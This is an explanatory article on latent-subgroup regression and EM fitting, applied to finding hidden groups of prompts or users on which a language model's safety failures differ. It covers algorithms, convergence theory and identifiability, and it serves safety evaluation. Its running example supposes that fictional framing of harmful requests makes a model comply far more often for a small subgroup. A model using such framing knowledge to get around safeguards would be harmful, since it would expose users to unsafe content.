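# Latent-subgroup regression for finding hidden groups of prompts or users on which a model's safety behaviour differs

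## What is a hidden slice, and how could a regression find it?

Latent-subgroup regression is a family of statistical methods for data in which records follow different patterns and nobody has noted which pattern each record follows. The methods fit several regressions at once and sort the records among them. Economists, market researchers and medical statisticians have used them for decades under various names. In AI safety testing, the records are a language model's replies to test prompts, and the aim is to find a slice, meaning a subset of prompts or users on which the model fails differently than it does on the rest. A slice is hidden when no label in the data marks its members.

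Slices matter because safety results are usually reported as averages, and two models with the same average can fail on different kinds of prompts. HELM Safety, a public benchmark suite, averages results from five datasets into one score per model. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined one of the five, HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Across 81 language models, a statistical model with a single "refusal ability" predicted held-out results less accurately than one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text.

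HarmBench's developers had already labelled those categories, though, so anyone who suspects one of them can compute its failure rate. Unlabelled subsets are harder to check. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) documented performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of medical images. According to the paper, even results on held-out test data can be falsely reassuring when nobody has labelled such subsets.

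### The outcome, the features and the hidden label

The outcome Y is 1 when a reply is unsafe and 0 when it is safe. A judge, often a second language model, assigns these labels, and the choice of judge matters. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that evaluators agreed almost perfectly about wrongful refusals of harmless requests (r = 0.990) but only weakly about harmful compliance in borderline replies (r = 0.356). Y therefore depends on the judge, and a group of prompts on which the judge errs can look just like a group on which the model misbehaves.

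The features x are numbers that describe the prompt or the user, such as the length of the request, its language, and whether it asks for fiction. Regressing a model's scored output on such features is an established way to study prompts. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes running a model on many variants of a prompt and regressing the score on the components each variant contains, using logistic regression when the score is pass or fail.

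Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the products to a constant called the intercept, and passes the sum through the S-shaped curve σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns it into a probability of failure. A positive coefficient means failure becomes more likely as the feature increases, and a coefficient of zero means the feature makes no difference.

An ordinary logistic regression applies one set of coefficients to everyone. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, point out that this can misdescribe data where the link between features and outcome varies between individuals. Their example comes from AI training, where developers fit a logistic model to people's choices between pairs of replies even though those people disagree systematically.

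A mixture of regressions allows for such variation. Each unit, meaning one prompt or one user, carries an unrecorded label Z, which takes a value from 1 to K. Units with Z = k follow regression k, with its own coefficient vector β_k (the intercept included), and the mixing weight π_k is the share of units that do so. An evaluator who cannot see Z observes only the weighted average of the K regressions:

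P(Y = 1 | x) = π₁ σ(x·β₁) + π₂ σ(x·β₂) + … + π_K σ(x·β_K)

An evaluator may also record several outcomes for each unit, such as by sending the same prompt ten times. Hayashida and Sugasawa (2026), in *Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures*, model the number of failures among a unit's m outcomes as binomial, with failure probability σ(x·β_k) for a unit in group k. All m outcomes share the same group label.

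Latent-subgroup regression assumes that the population falls into K distinct groups. An older alternative lets coefficients vary smoothly across individuals, following a bell curve, and Li and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the variation. If users' effect on the model varies gradually from slight to strong, a two-group fit can still be a useful approximation, but the groups are partly a product of the method.

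### An example: requests framed as fiction

Suppose a developer tests a model on harmful requests, some put plainly and some framed as fiction ("write a scene in which a chemist explains ..."). The developer doesn't know that the units fall into two groups.

| | Share of units | Failure rate, plain request | Failure rate, framed as fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| Group B | 5% | 2% | 20% |
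| All units pooled | 100% | 2% | 2.9% |

Group B might consist of prompts on a subject nobody thought to tag, or of users with a particular way of writing. The pooled failure rate for framed requests is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. With 10,000 units, one reply from each and half of them framed, the developer would expect about 100 failures among the plain requests and 145 among the framed ones. An ordinary logistic regression on these data would give a framing coefficient of about 0.38, a mild effect that seems to apply to all units. The true coefficient is 0 in group A and about 2.5 in group B.

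The 2.9% is correct as an average, but it is a poor guide to risk because it doesn't describe any actual unit. The framing has no effect on nineteen units in twenty and multiplies the failure rate by ten for the other one.

Sorting the prompts by their features would not reveal group B, because both groups contain plain and framed requests. Group B differs in how framing relates to failure. *Moderation with a latent class variable* (Arch, Nylund-Gibson and Ing, 2026) distinguishes regression mixtures from analyses in which the researcher first forms groups from other measurements and then compares regressions across them. In a regression mixture, the differences between the regressions define the groups.

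### Different failure rates and different triggers

If two groups differ only in how often the model fails, their regressions have different intercepts but the same coefficients on the features. If they differ in what makes the model fail, those coefficients differ too. DeSarbo, Ansari and colleagues (1997), in *Representing Heterogeneity in Consumer Response Models*, call the first response heterogeneity and the second structural heterogeneity. They illustrate the second with a market of two equal segments. Buyers in one segment read a high price as a sign of quality and buy more as the price rises, while buyers in the other want the cheapest brand. A single regression fitted to both segments gives a flat line, as if price had no influence on anybody.

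Grün and Leisch, in *Applications of finite mixtures of regression models*, refit real data from a 22-centre trial of beta-blockers after heart attacks. They found three groups of centres, with death rates among untreated patients of roughly 6%, 10% and 17%. They compared models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters; lower values are better. The BIC was 341.4 when the drug's coefficient was the same in all three groups and 346.9 when it could vary. So the centres differed in their baseline death rates but, as far as the data showed, not in how patients responded to treatment. In a second multi-centre trial, the model with a varying drug effect had the lower BIC, but this is thin evidence for a difference in coefficients, because the gap was small (154.3 against 156.3) and one of the three groups was a single site.

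Opposite effects that nearly cancel, as in the price example, also occur in real data. *Latent Class‐Specific Psychosocial and Behavioral Determinants of Preventive Behavioral Intentions*, a survey of 149 Korean adults, related people's intention to protect themselves against new infectious diseases to their experiences and attitudes. In the pooled regression, the coefficient for a past COVID-19 infection was only 0.035. In the two-group model, it was 0.291 in one group and −0.242 in the other. These numbers illustrate the pattern but are weak evidence for it, because the sample was small and the fitting procedure chose the groups partly because their coefficients differed.

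For safety testing, the difference in triggers is more worrying because it can have almost no effect on average failure rates. If half of all requests use the fictional framing, group B fails 11% of the time against 2% for group A, and even a crude comparison would reveal a problem, provided one knew who was in each group. If only one request in a hundred uses it, group B's average drops to about 2.2%, even though the weakness is just as severe.

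The usual measure of the separation between two groups reflects this. Hayashida and Sugasawa define it as ρ = √(ΔᵀΣΔ), where Δ = β₁ − β₂ is the difference between the two coefficient vectors and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the data, which measures how large the features typically are. In the fiction example, ρ is about 1.8 when half the requests are framed and about 0.25 when one in a hundred is. An evaluator can therefore raise the separation without changing the model, by choosing test prompts that contain the suspected trigger more often.

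### Four tasks that are easily confused

"Finding a hidden slice" can mean at least four things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

Detecting a second group means showing that a single regression cannot account for the data. This result applies to the whole collection of units and does not establish which group each unit belongs to.

Estimating the groups means recovering the mixing weights and the coefficients. In the example, the developer would learn that fictional framing raises the failure rate from 2% to 20% for about 5% of units. This would be useful even if the developer didn't know which units those were, because they could train the model harder against fictional framing in general.

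To identify a group's members, the evaluator has to work out Z for units already tested. This uses the responsibility, which is the fitted probability that a unit belongs to a given group once its features and outcomes are known. Bayes' rule gives it as the group's mixing weight times the probability of the unit's outcomes in that group, divided by the sum of the same product over all groups. If a framed request produced one unsafe reply, its responsibility for group B is (0.05 × 0.20) / 0.029, or about 34%. A framed request with a safe reply gets about 4%, and a plain request stays at 5% whatever the reply, because the groups behave identically on plain requests. So even if the evaluator knows the true coefficients, the best guess for each of the 145 failing framed requests is group A, which is wrong for about 50 of them.

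Hayashida and Sugasawa show that this gap between detecting a group and identifying its members is inherent in pass-or-fail data with a fixed number of trials per unit. More units add evidence that a second group exists, but they don't add information about any one unit's label. A standard selection criterion can therefore favour two groups even when the labels are little better than guesses.

Predicting a new prompt's group before the model has answered it is a separate problem, because there is no outcome yet and the prediction can use only the features. Kuang and Ooi (2025), in *Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression*, attribute much of the confusion in applied work to users who don't distinguish between analysing existing data and predicting new cases. They call a dataset X-predictable if the features alone are enough to assign a case to its group with high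 confidence. A dataset can fail to be X-predictable even when its groups are easy to tell apart once the outcomes are known.

The fiction example fails this test if group B is equally common among plain and framed requests. The mixture's forecast for a new framed request is then 2.9%, the same as the ordinary regression's, so the mixture would not help a developer screen risky prompts before the model replies.

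Membership can be predicted when some recorded variable is related to it. A gating model adds that relation to the mixture by letting the weights depend on further variables w. Grün and Leisch (2008), in *FlexMix Version 2*, a guide to widely available software for these models, use the form π_k(w) = exp(w·α_k) / Σ_j exp(w·α_j), where the vectors α are additional coefficients to estimate. They also report that in marketing, age and gender are often related to customer segments but generally do poorly as a way to divide customers in advance. The subject or language of a prompt may well be a similarly poor way to divide prompts.

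### Where the method comes from

The earliest of these models came from econometrics and dealt with changes over time. Quandt (1958) considered a series of observations that follows one regression up to an unknown moment and another afterwards, and proposed estimating that moment by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. In *The Estimation of Structural Shifts by Switching Regressions* (Goldfeld and Quandt, 1973), the data can switch between regressions more than once and in any order. In one version, the regression that applies, or regime, depends on whether an observed variable has crossed a threshold, as when wages respond differently to unemployment once inflation passes a certain level. In another, each observation falls into one of two regimes with unknown probabilities λ and 1 − λ. This second version is a mixture of regressions,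 with λ as the mixing weight. Goldfeld and Quandt added that λ could depend on another variable, which would now be called a gating model.

A second line of work began with cluster analysis. DeSarbo and colleagues trace the term "clusterwise linear regression" to Späth, who in 1979 wanted to find clusters and their regression coefficients at the same time. Early versions assigned each case to exactly one cluster. Market researchers then developed a probabilistic version, called latent structure or latent class regression, to divide customers by what moves them to buy. In this version, a customer belongs to each segment with some probability. They typically fitted it with the EM algorithm, which alternates between computing these probabilities, called responsibilities, and refitting the regressions.

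The approach spread from marketing to health research, psychology and education, as Kim, Lamont and colleagues (2016) recount in *Impact of an equality constraint on the class-specific residual variances*. Medical applications made explicit the choice of which unit to assign to a group. The beta-blocker analysis assigns each centre to one group, including both its treated and untreated patients. *Latent Patient Cluster Discovery for Robust Future Forecasting and New-Patient Generalization*, a study of hearing loss, keeps each series of a patient's measurements in a single group. An evaluator who follows users across many conversations must also choose which unit to assign.

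Much of this work dealt with continuous outcomes such as wages, ratings or hearing thresholds. Statisticians have fitted mixtures to yes-or-no outcomes since at least the late 1980s, but Li and colleagues judge that theoretical guarantees for finite samples and for the algorithms remain much less developed for logistic mixtures than for Gaussian ones.

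## How do the fitting algorithms work, and when do they reach the right answer?

The standard algorithms start with a guess at either the group each unit belongs to or the regression for each group, use it to work out the other, and repeat, because the evaluator knows neither at the start. Working out the regressions from the groups takes one ordinary regression per group, and it is easy to work out the groups by finding which regression fits each unit best.

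The theory is most complete for continuous outcomes, such as a harm score from 0 to 100 that a judge gives each reply. Pass-or-fail outcomes pose additional difficulties. For a continuous outcome, a unit in group k has the score y = x·β_k + ε, where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. Most of the theory assumes the noise follows a bell curve.

### Hard assignment and EM

Hard assignment works as follows.

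1. Choose starting coefficient vectors β₁, …, β_K.
2. Assign each unit i to the regression that comes closest to its score, meaning the k with the smallest (y_i − x_i·β_k)².
3. Refit each regression by least squares to its own units: β_k = (Σ x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ Σ x_i y_i, with both sums running over the units in group k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unit changes group.

The procedure minimises Σ_i min_k (y_i − x_i·β_k)², the sum of each unit's squared error from its best-fitting line. Neither step can raise this total, so the procedure always stops, though it may stop well above the lowest possible value. K-means clustering works the same way, with averages in place of regressions.

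EM (expectation-maximisation) lets a unit belong partly to several groups.

1. Choose starting values for the coefficients β_k, the mixing weights π_k and the noise level σ.
2. Compute each unit's responsibilities: r_ik = π_k exp(−(y_i − x_i·β_k)²/2σ²) / Σ_j π_j exp(−(y_i − x_i·β_j)²/2σ²).
3. Refit each regression to all the units, weighted by responsibility: β_k = (Σ_i r_ik x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_i r_ik x_i y_i. Set π_k to the average of r_ik over all units. If σ is unknown, set σ² to Σ_i Σ_k r_ik (y_i − x_i·β_k)² / n, where n is the number of units.
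4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates hardly change.

EM maximises the likelihood of the observed scores, and no round of EM can lower it. As the noise level σ shrinks towards zero, each unit's largest responsibility approaches 1, and EM turns into hard assignment.

*Unsupervised Liu-type Shrinkage Estimators for Mixture of Regression Models* (2022) describes a hybrid called "classification EM", which computes responsibilities and then assigns each unit wholly to its most probable group before refitting. Authors also use the names loosely. In *Alternating Minimization for Mixed Linear Regression*, Yi, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2013) present what they call the first performance guarantee for EM on this problem, but their algorithm assigns every unit wholly to one line, so the guarantee is for hard assignment as defined above.

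Both algorithms return K regressions whether or not the data contain K groups. Ghosh and Mazumdar (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Mixed Linear Regressions with EM and AM Algorithms*, studied the case where no true mixture exists, using versions that take small steps towards the new fit instead of refitting completely. Given a good starting point, hard assignment approaches the K lines with the lowest total error, as defined above. EM approaches the lines that minimise a total in which every line's error is weighted by its responsibility. The two sets of lines can differ, and neither need correspond to real groups.

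### A worked example with six points

Two lines through the origin fit the points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), (1, −1), (2, −2) and (3, −3) exactly. The first three points lie on a line of slope 2, and the last three lie on a line of slope −1.

Suppose hard assignment starts with slopes 1 and 0. The point (1, 2) is 1 away from the line of slope 1 and 2 away from the line of slope 0, so it joins the first line. The point (1, −1) is 2 away from the first line and 1 away from the second, so it joins the second. The other four points are multiples of these two, and each joins the same line as the point it is a multiple of. The least-squares slope for a line through the origin is Σxy / Σx², so one round gives both true slopes, 28/14 = 2 for the first line and −14/14 = −1 for the second.

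If the starting slopes are 3 and 2.5, the line of slope 2.5 is closer to every point. For example, it misses (1, 2) by 0.5 instead of 1, and (1, −1) by 3.5 instead of 4. All six points join it, and its new slope is (28 − 14)/28 = 0.5. The other line has no points, so step 3 cannot give it a slope.

The result now depends on how the program handles the empty line. If the program drops it, the fit stays at a single slope of 0.5 with a total squared error of 63, although a perfect fit exists. If the program leaves it at slope 3, the fit recovers, because the three upper points are now closer to slope 3 than to slope 0.5. With starting slopes of 4 and 2.5, keeping the empty line doesn't help. The upper points are closer to slope 0.5 than to slope 4, so the line stays empty permanently.

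EM is less fragile here because every point keeps some weight in fitting each line. With σ = 1 and both mixing weights held at one half, EM moves from slopes 3 and 2.5 to about 1.74 and 0.43 after one round, and to 1.99 and −0.94 after two. But EM can also get stuck. If both lines start with the same slope, each point counts equally toward both, so they both refit to the pooled regression and never separate.

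### Why hard assignment exaggerates the differences

The six points have no noise, but when scores are noisy and the groups overlap, hard assignment has a bias that more data cannot remove. Some units from group A fall closer to group B's line because of noise, and hard assignment puts them in B. This removes units from A whose noise pointed towards B, so the remaining units lie too far from B on average. The same happens in the other direction, so the fitted lines end up too far apart.

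The bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there is one feature x, which follows a standard normal distribution, the noise in the outcome y has standard deviation 1, and two equal groups have slopes b and −b. When the fitted slopes are equal and opposite, hard assignment sends a unit to the rising line whenever x and y have the same sign. With unlimited data, the rising line's fitted slope is then the average of |xy|, which equals (2/π)(1 + b·arctan b).

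| True slopes | Slopes from hard assignment |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (only one group) | 0.64 and −0.64 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.78 and −0.78 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.14 and −1.14 |
| 3 and −3 | 3.02 and −3.02 |

The first row matters most for finding hidden slices. In that row, the feature has no effect on anyone, yet hard assignment returns two groups in which it has strong and opposite effects. *Soft clustering analysis of galaxy morphologies* (2010) shows the same bias in group averages. A hard cut between two overlapping classes gives strongly biased means, and the bias grows as the classes move closer together.

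EM avoids this when the model is correct. At the true parameters, each responsibility is the actual probability that a unit with those features and that score belongs to the group. A unit halfway between two equally common groups counts half towards each. Averaged over the population, the weighted units stand in exactly for the group's real members, so the weighted errors cancel just as they would if the labels were known:

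E[r_k · x(y − x·β_k)] = π_k · E[x(y − x·β_k) | group k] = 0

The true coefficients are therefore a fixed point of EM, and Kwon and Caramanis (2019) build their proof on this fact in *EM Converges for a Mixture of Many Linear Regressions*. They also point out that several procedures with guarantees for noiseless data, including hard assignment, no longer converge to the true coefficients when the data are noisy.

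This argument assumes unlimited data. *Bias-Reduced Estimation of Finite Mixtures* (2026) shows that in finite samples, maximum-likelihood estimates of a mixture can be severely biased, whichever algorithm finds the maximum. Its remedy returns to classifying units, with a classifier whose errors vanish as data accumulate. No such classifier exists when each unit has a single noisy score and the groups overlap, because many units would be ambiguous even if we knew the true coefficients.

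The bias may be small in practice. Kuang and Ooi's large randomised comparison in 2024 found no significant difference in solution quality between hard and soft assignment. This result is compatible with the table if most of the test problems had little noise, since the bias at slopes of ±3 is under 1%. However, the result would be a poor reason to use hard assignment on a weak slice.

### How to find a good starting point

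Even without noise, no known method fits a mixture of regressions quickly in every case. Yi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums. For each number a_i, they create one record that requires the i-th coefficient to equal a_i and another that requires it to equal 0. Each of the two lines must fit a different record of the pair, which places a_i in one of two sets. A final record requires the coefficients of one line to add up to half the list's total. Two lines can fit all the records exactly only if an equal split exists.

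A guarantee therefore has to assume something about the data. Yi and colleagues assumed two groups, no noise, coefficient vectors of equal length, and features that follow independent standard bell curves. Their main contribution was a way to choose the start, called spectral initialisation. It computes the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ_i y_i² x_i x_iᵀ

and finds its two leading eigenvectors, which are the directions in which M is largest. Units with large scores tend to have features that point along, or directly against, their own group's coefficient vector. Squaring the score removes the sign, so both cases count. Under the assumptions, and with coefficient vectors of length 1, the expected value of M is the identity matrix plus 2(π₁β₁β₁ᵀ + π₂β₂β₂ᵀ), whose two leading directions span the plane containing β₁ and β₂. The algorithm then tries pairs of directions in that plane and keeps the pair with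 the lowest total error. The number of pairs doesn't grow with the number of features.

From such a start, each round of hard assignment halves the error with high probability. The proof requires a fresh batch of data in every round (resampling) so that the current estimates are independent of the data used to update them. The authors believe only the proof needs resampling and expect reusing the data to work better in practice. With d features, exact recovery needs on the order of d·log²d records, close to the minimum of about d.

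In simulations with 10 features and 300 records, the spectral start led to exact recovery within seven rounds, while random starts were still far from the right answer. The theorem's conditions are harder to meet when one group is rare, because the permitted starting error is proportional to the smaller mixing weight and the number of records needed per round is inversely proportional to it. Compared with two equal groups, a group that contains 5% of units needs a starting error one-tenth as large and ten times as many records per round.

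### When a random start is enough

With two groups, EM may not need a special start. Kwon, Qian and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of the EM Algorithm*, proved that EM reaches the true coefficients from a random start, whatever the noise level. The proof covers a narrow model in which the two groups are equally common, their coefficient vectors are exact opposites (β* and −β*), the noise level is known, and the features are again independent and each follow a standard bell curve.

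*Estimating the Coefficients of a Mixture of Two Linear Regressions* (2017) found that EM can fail when the starting direction is too poorly aligned with the true one. Kwon and colleagues attributed this to saddle points at right angles to β*, where the likelihood is flat but not at a maximum. Near these points, a round of EM can move the estimate farther from β*. Their proof therefore tracks the angle between the estimate and β* instead of the distance. With unlimited data, the angle shrinks in every round unless the start is at an exact right angle, which has zero probability for a random start. In d dimensions, a random start is nearly at a right angle, with a cosine of about 1/√d, but the number of rounds needed to move away from the right angle grows only with log d. Once the angle is small, the distance shrinks steadily too.

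Kwon and colleagues note that with three or more groups, EM may fail to converge to the right answer. *Local Minima Structures in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) describes the better-understood case of mixtures of bell curves, where false optima provably exist once there are three components, and unequal mixing weights can create more. In a false optimum, one fitted component may cover two real groups while two others split another real group.

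Kwon and Caramanis showed that EM still reaches the right answer for K noisy groups if it starts close enough. Let R be the smallest distance between any two groups' coefficient vectors, in units of the noise level. For groups of equal size, their proof requires R to be at least of order K, up to logarithmic factors, and each starting vector to be within a distance of order R/K of its group's true coefficient vector. Each round then needs about K²d/ε² fresh records to reach an error of ε.

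Unequal groups make the conditions much stricter, because the required R grows with the ratio of the largest mixing weight to the smallest, which is 19 for a 95/5 split. The authors don't know whether the condition is necessary or only convenient for the proof, but they note that it restricts the result to data in which one could label most units correctly if one knew the true coefficients. The result therefore doesn't cover a slice with a weak effect.

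The theorem also does not provide a way to find the starting point. Methods based on third-order averages of the data can find one if the groups' coefficient vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Without that condition, Kwon and Caramanis knew of no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. A group in which no feature has any effect violates the condition, because its coefficients are all zero and a vector of zeros is never independent of the others.

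### What happens when the signal is weak

Whether EM converges doesn't determine how accurate it can be when groups are close together. Kwon, Ho and Caramanis (2021), in *On the Minimax Optimality of the EM Algorithm*, settled the question of accuracy for the model with two equal, opposite groups and known noise. Let η be the length of β* divided by σ, which is half the separation between the groups in units of the noise. The table gives the order of magnitude of the error and the number of rounds, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. The last column is for 10 features and 10,000 records.

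| Signal | Error in β* | Rounds of EM | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: η above about 1 | (d/n)^(1/2) | log(n/d) | 0.03 |
| Middle: η between (d/n)^(1/4) and 1 | (1/η)·(d/n)^(1/2) | (1/η²)·log(n/d) | 0.1 at η = 0.3 |
| Weak: η below (d/n)^(1/4) | (d/n)^(1/4) | (n/d)^(1/2) | 0.18 |

No algorithm can beat these error rates by more than constants and logarithmic factors, which is what "minimax optimality" in the title means. So when EM does badly on a weak signal, switching to another algorithm won't help much. Halving the error takes four times as much data when the signal is strong and sixteen times as much when it is weak.

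When two equally common groups have opposite coefficients, the average score at any value of the features is zero, whatever β* is. An evaluator can therefore estimate β* only from the extra spread of the scores, which depends on the square of β*. The error in estimating that square is about (d/n)^(1/2), and taking the square root gives a fourth-root error of about (d/n)^(1/4) for β*.

In the weak range, the error is at least as large as the coefficients, so the fitted groups might be mostly noise even though EM has converged properly. But the boundary of this range falls as the number of records grows. At η = 0.3 and five features, (d/n)^(1/4) falls below η at roughly 600 records, and simulations at that signal strength show a visible change from the slow rate to the fast one as the data grow.

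Weak signals also make EM slow. A hundredfold increase in data then requires about ten times as many rounds, whereas with a strong signal it adds only a few. Programs usually stop when the estimates barely change between rounds, which on a weak signal can happen long before EM converges. An evaluator should therefore tighten the stopping rule and check that the answer stays the same.

Real slices rarely make up half of the data, and their share isn't known in advance. *Structural Properties, Cycloid Trajectories and Non-Asymptotic Guarantees of EM Algorithm* (Luo and Hashemi, 2025) extends the analysis to two opposite groups with unknown and possibly unequal mixing weights. Luo and Hashemi proved convergence from any starting point with a finite amount of data, but only when the data has no noise.

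### How EM performs on simulated problems

Theorems give sufficient conditions for EM to reach the right answer. It could also succeed outside those conditions, but tests on simulated data suggest that it often doesn't when there are more than two groups. Kuang and Ooi generated 1,000 random problems for each combination of settings, all with noisy continuous outcomes and groups whose features overlapped completely. They scored each fit by how close its coefficients were to the true ones. Standard EM was reliable only for two groups and very few features. Their earlier comparison had found that it could do badly with three groups and ten features.

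Nearly all the observed failures involved a collapsed group, like the empty line in the six-point example. One line fits the members of two real groups, and another has almost no points. Moving a single line slightly doesn't correct the fit, because both lines have to be near their true positions at the same time, and the chance of that falls quickly as K grows.

Their incremental seeded EM adds two repairs:

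- When a group's share falls below 10% of the data, the algorithm picks a group that may have absorbed another, with larger groups more likely to be picked, and splits it in two. It finds the new lines either from points far from the old line, where the real groups are well apart, or from points near it, where they cross.
- When the fit has settled, the algorithm breaks up the best solutions so far (it keeps up to five), recombines their groups, and starts again from the most promising combination.

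With at most ten restarts, the new algorithm solved problems with three groups and up to about 50 features. Ordinary restarts of standard EM soon stopped helping as problems grew. The new algorithm also performed better than standard EM when group sizes were unequal and when the researchers replaced 10% of the scores with random values, though the random values made both methods perform considerably worse.

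These tests were fairly easy. In the main comparisons, the noise was only a fifth as large as the variation that the features explained, and accuracy dropped sharply once the noise became too large. More data helped, but computing time grew roughly as n^2.5, so ten times as many records took about 300 times as long. The 10% threshold is awkward for safety work because a real subgroup containing 5% of the records would trigger the repair repeatedly. Kuang and Ooi argue that this does no harm because the large group's line is almost certainly right by then, and the algorithm keeps the best fit found so far for the small group.

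Yi and colleagues' results on starting points conflict with those of Kuang and Ooi, who found that no method of choosing a start beat random starts when the groups' features overlapped completely, and that elaborate methods often did worse than K-means when the overlap was not complete. The spectral start did very well in Yi and colleagues' simulations, but those had two groups, no noise and exactly the kind of features the method was designed for. For messier data, Kuang and Ooi's broader comparison is the better guide, and it supports using many starts that are quick to compute, plus some way of reviving collapsed groups.

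### How safety data depart from the assumptions

Most of the proofs require the features to be independent and to follow a standard normal distribution. Features in a safety log often don't meet these conditions. They are often yes-or-no tags, such as whether a request uses a fictional framing, or skewed quantities, such as length. They also tend to be correlated. For example, fictional requests are usually longer.

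The difference can make a method fail completely. Suppose every feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, only the framing matters, and it raises the score in one group as much as it lowers it in the other. Without noise, y² is then the same for every unit, and Yi and colleagues' matrix M is on average a multiple of the identity, so its eigenvectors contain no information about which feature is the trigger. Ghosh and Mazumdar corrected an earlier theorem they had co-authored, which was stated for bounded features in general but holds only for bell-curve ones.

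*Expectation Maximization (EM) Converges for General Agnostic Mixtures* (Ghosh, 2026) removes the requirement. Its result, for a gradient version of EM, assumes independent records, a well-behaved measure of error and a start reasonably close to the answer, and it leaves a small error that further rounds don't eliminate. It also assumes that every record fits its own group's regression well and every other group's badly. In the earlier example of requests framed as fiction, the two groups behave identically on plain requests, so half of the records would violate this condition. Independence is also doubtful when a test set contains many variants of one template.

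The theorems for two opposite groups also assume that a feature raises harm in one group exactly as much as it lowers it in the other, whereas a typical slice has a trigger that affects harm in one group but not in the rest. If the groups are equally common, subtracting the pooled regression turns any pair of regressions into an opposite pair. With a 95/5 split this doesn't work, because the pooled regression is close to the large group's regression, not midway between the two.

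Several of the results also assume that the noise level σ is known. In a safety log, much of the noise comes from the judge, and nobody knows its size in advance. If the evaluator sets σ too low, EM behaves more like hard assignment and exaggerates the differences between groups. If σ is too high, real groups can merge.

Estimating σ from the data helps, but if each group has its own noise level, as in *Unsupervised learning of regression mixture models with unknown number of components* (2014), the likelihood can grow without limit. This happens when a group's line passes exactly through a few points and its estimated noise shrinks to zero. Harm scores are prone to this problem because a model that refuses most harmful requests will score exactly zero on many of them, and a group made up of those zeros would look like a perfect fit. The usual protection is to set a lower limit on each group's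 noise.

Finally, the proofs assume that the number of groups is correct. *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2025) analyses EM when it fits two groups to data that contain only one. With d features and n records, if the mixing weights are fixed at nearly equal values, EM converges slowly and the error is of order (d/n)^(1/4). If the weights are clearly unequal, EM converges quickly and the error is of order (d/n)^(1/2). For 10 features and 10,000 records, these errors are about 0.18 and 0.03 noise standard deviations. An evaluator who fits two equally weighted groups to a uniform population can therefore expect to see a modest difference between them that doesn't exist.

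No theorem covers data like these, so an evaluator will learn more from simulations built on the actual test set. The evaluator can keep the real features, generate artificial scores from two regressions with a slice of known size and strength, and run the fit from many random starts. The share of simulations in which the fit recovers the known slice indicates how far to trust it on the real scores.

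## Can pass-or-fail results determine the groups at all?

More data usually makes the fitted groups more accurate. But two different descriptions of the groups sometimes predict exactly the same results, and then no algorithm can determine which is right, however many records it has. Statisticians call a model identifiable when this cannot happen, ignoring trivial ambiguities such as which group is called A and which B.

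Even continuous scores, which are easier to work with than pass-or-fail results, can leave the groups undetermined. Suppose each unit gives one harm score, the noise follows a bell curve, and the two groups are equally large. If scores cluster around 10 and 30 for plain requests, and around 20 and 50 for requests framed as fiction, two descriptions of the groups fit the data equally well.

| | Group A, plain → framed | Group B, plain → framed |
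|---|---|---|
| First description | 10 → 20 | 30 → 50 |
| Second description | 10 → 50 | 30 → 20 |

In the first description, framing makes replies somewhat more harmful in both groups. In the second, it makes them much more harmful in one group and less harmful in the other. Each unit appears only once, so nothing links a cluster among the plain requests to a cluster among the framed ones.

At any single value of the features, a mixture of bell curves determines its own centres and shares, but Christian Hennig showed in 2000 that this isn't enough to determine the groups, as Grün and Leisch (2008) recount in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Multinomial Logit Models*. The usual check for an ordinary regression, that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, isn't enough either. Under Hennig's coverage condition, the number of flat surfaces needed to cover all the observed feature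 values must be larger than the number of groups. With one feature, a "surface" is a single value, so two groups need at least three distinct values.

If each unit appears only once, a dataset with even one yes-or-no tag fails this condition for two groups. Two flat surfaces, one for records with the tag and one for records without it, cover all the records, however many other features there are.

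Failing the condition doesn't make every fit ambiguous. In Grün and Leisch's example of an ambiguous fit, the groups are the same size and differ only in how they respond to the tag. With a 95/5 split, the small cluster among framed requests must belong to the same group as the small cluster among plain ones. Unlimited data would therefore determine the groups in the fiction example if its scores were continuous.

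### What a single pass-or-fail outcome leaves open

When each unit has only one pass-or-fail outcome, the outcomes form no visible clusters, and the evaluator can learn only the share of units with features x that fail. This share is the average of the groups' failure rates. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (Do, Do and Nguyen, 2024) gives a minimal example. Two equal groups that fail 30% and 70% of the time produce the same data as two equal groups that fail 20% and 80% of the time, because both pairs average 50%.

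In the fiction example, an evaluator with unlimited data would learn only two failure rates, 2% for plain requests and 2.9% for framed ones. A two-group description has five unknowns: two failure rates for each group and the share of one group. Infinitely many such descriptions fit the two observed rates, including these four.

| Larger group, plain → framed | Smaller group, plain → framed |
|---|---|
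| 100% of units: 2% → 2.9% | none |
| 95% of units: 2% → 2% | 5% of units: 2% → 20% |
| 99% of units: 2% → 2% | 1% of units: 2% → 92% |
| 90% of units: 1% → 3% | 10% of units: 11% → 2% |

A developer would respond to these very differently. In the third row, fictional framing almost always defeats the model's safeguards for one unit in a hundred, whereas in the last row it makes the most vulnerable units safer.

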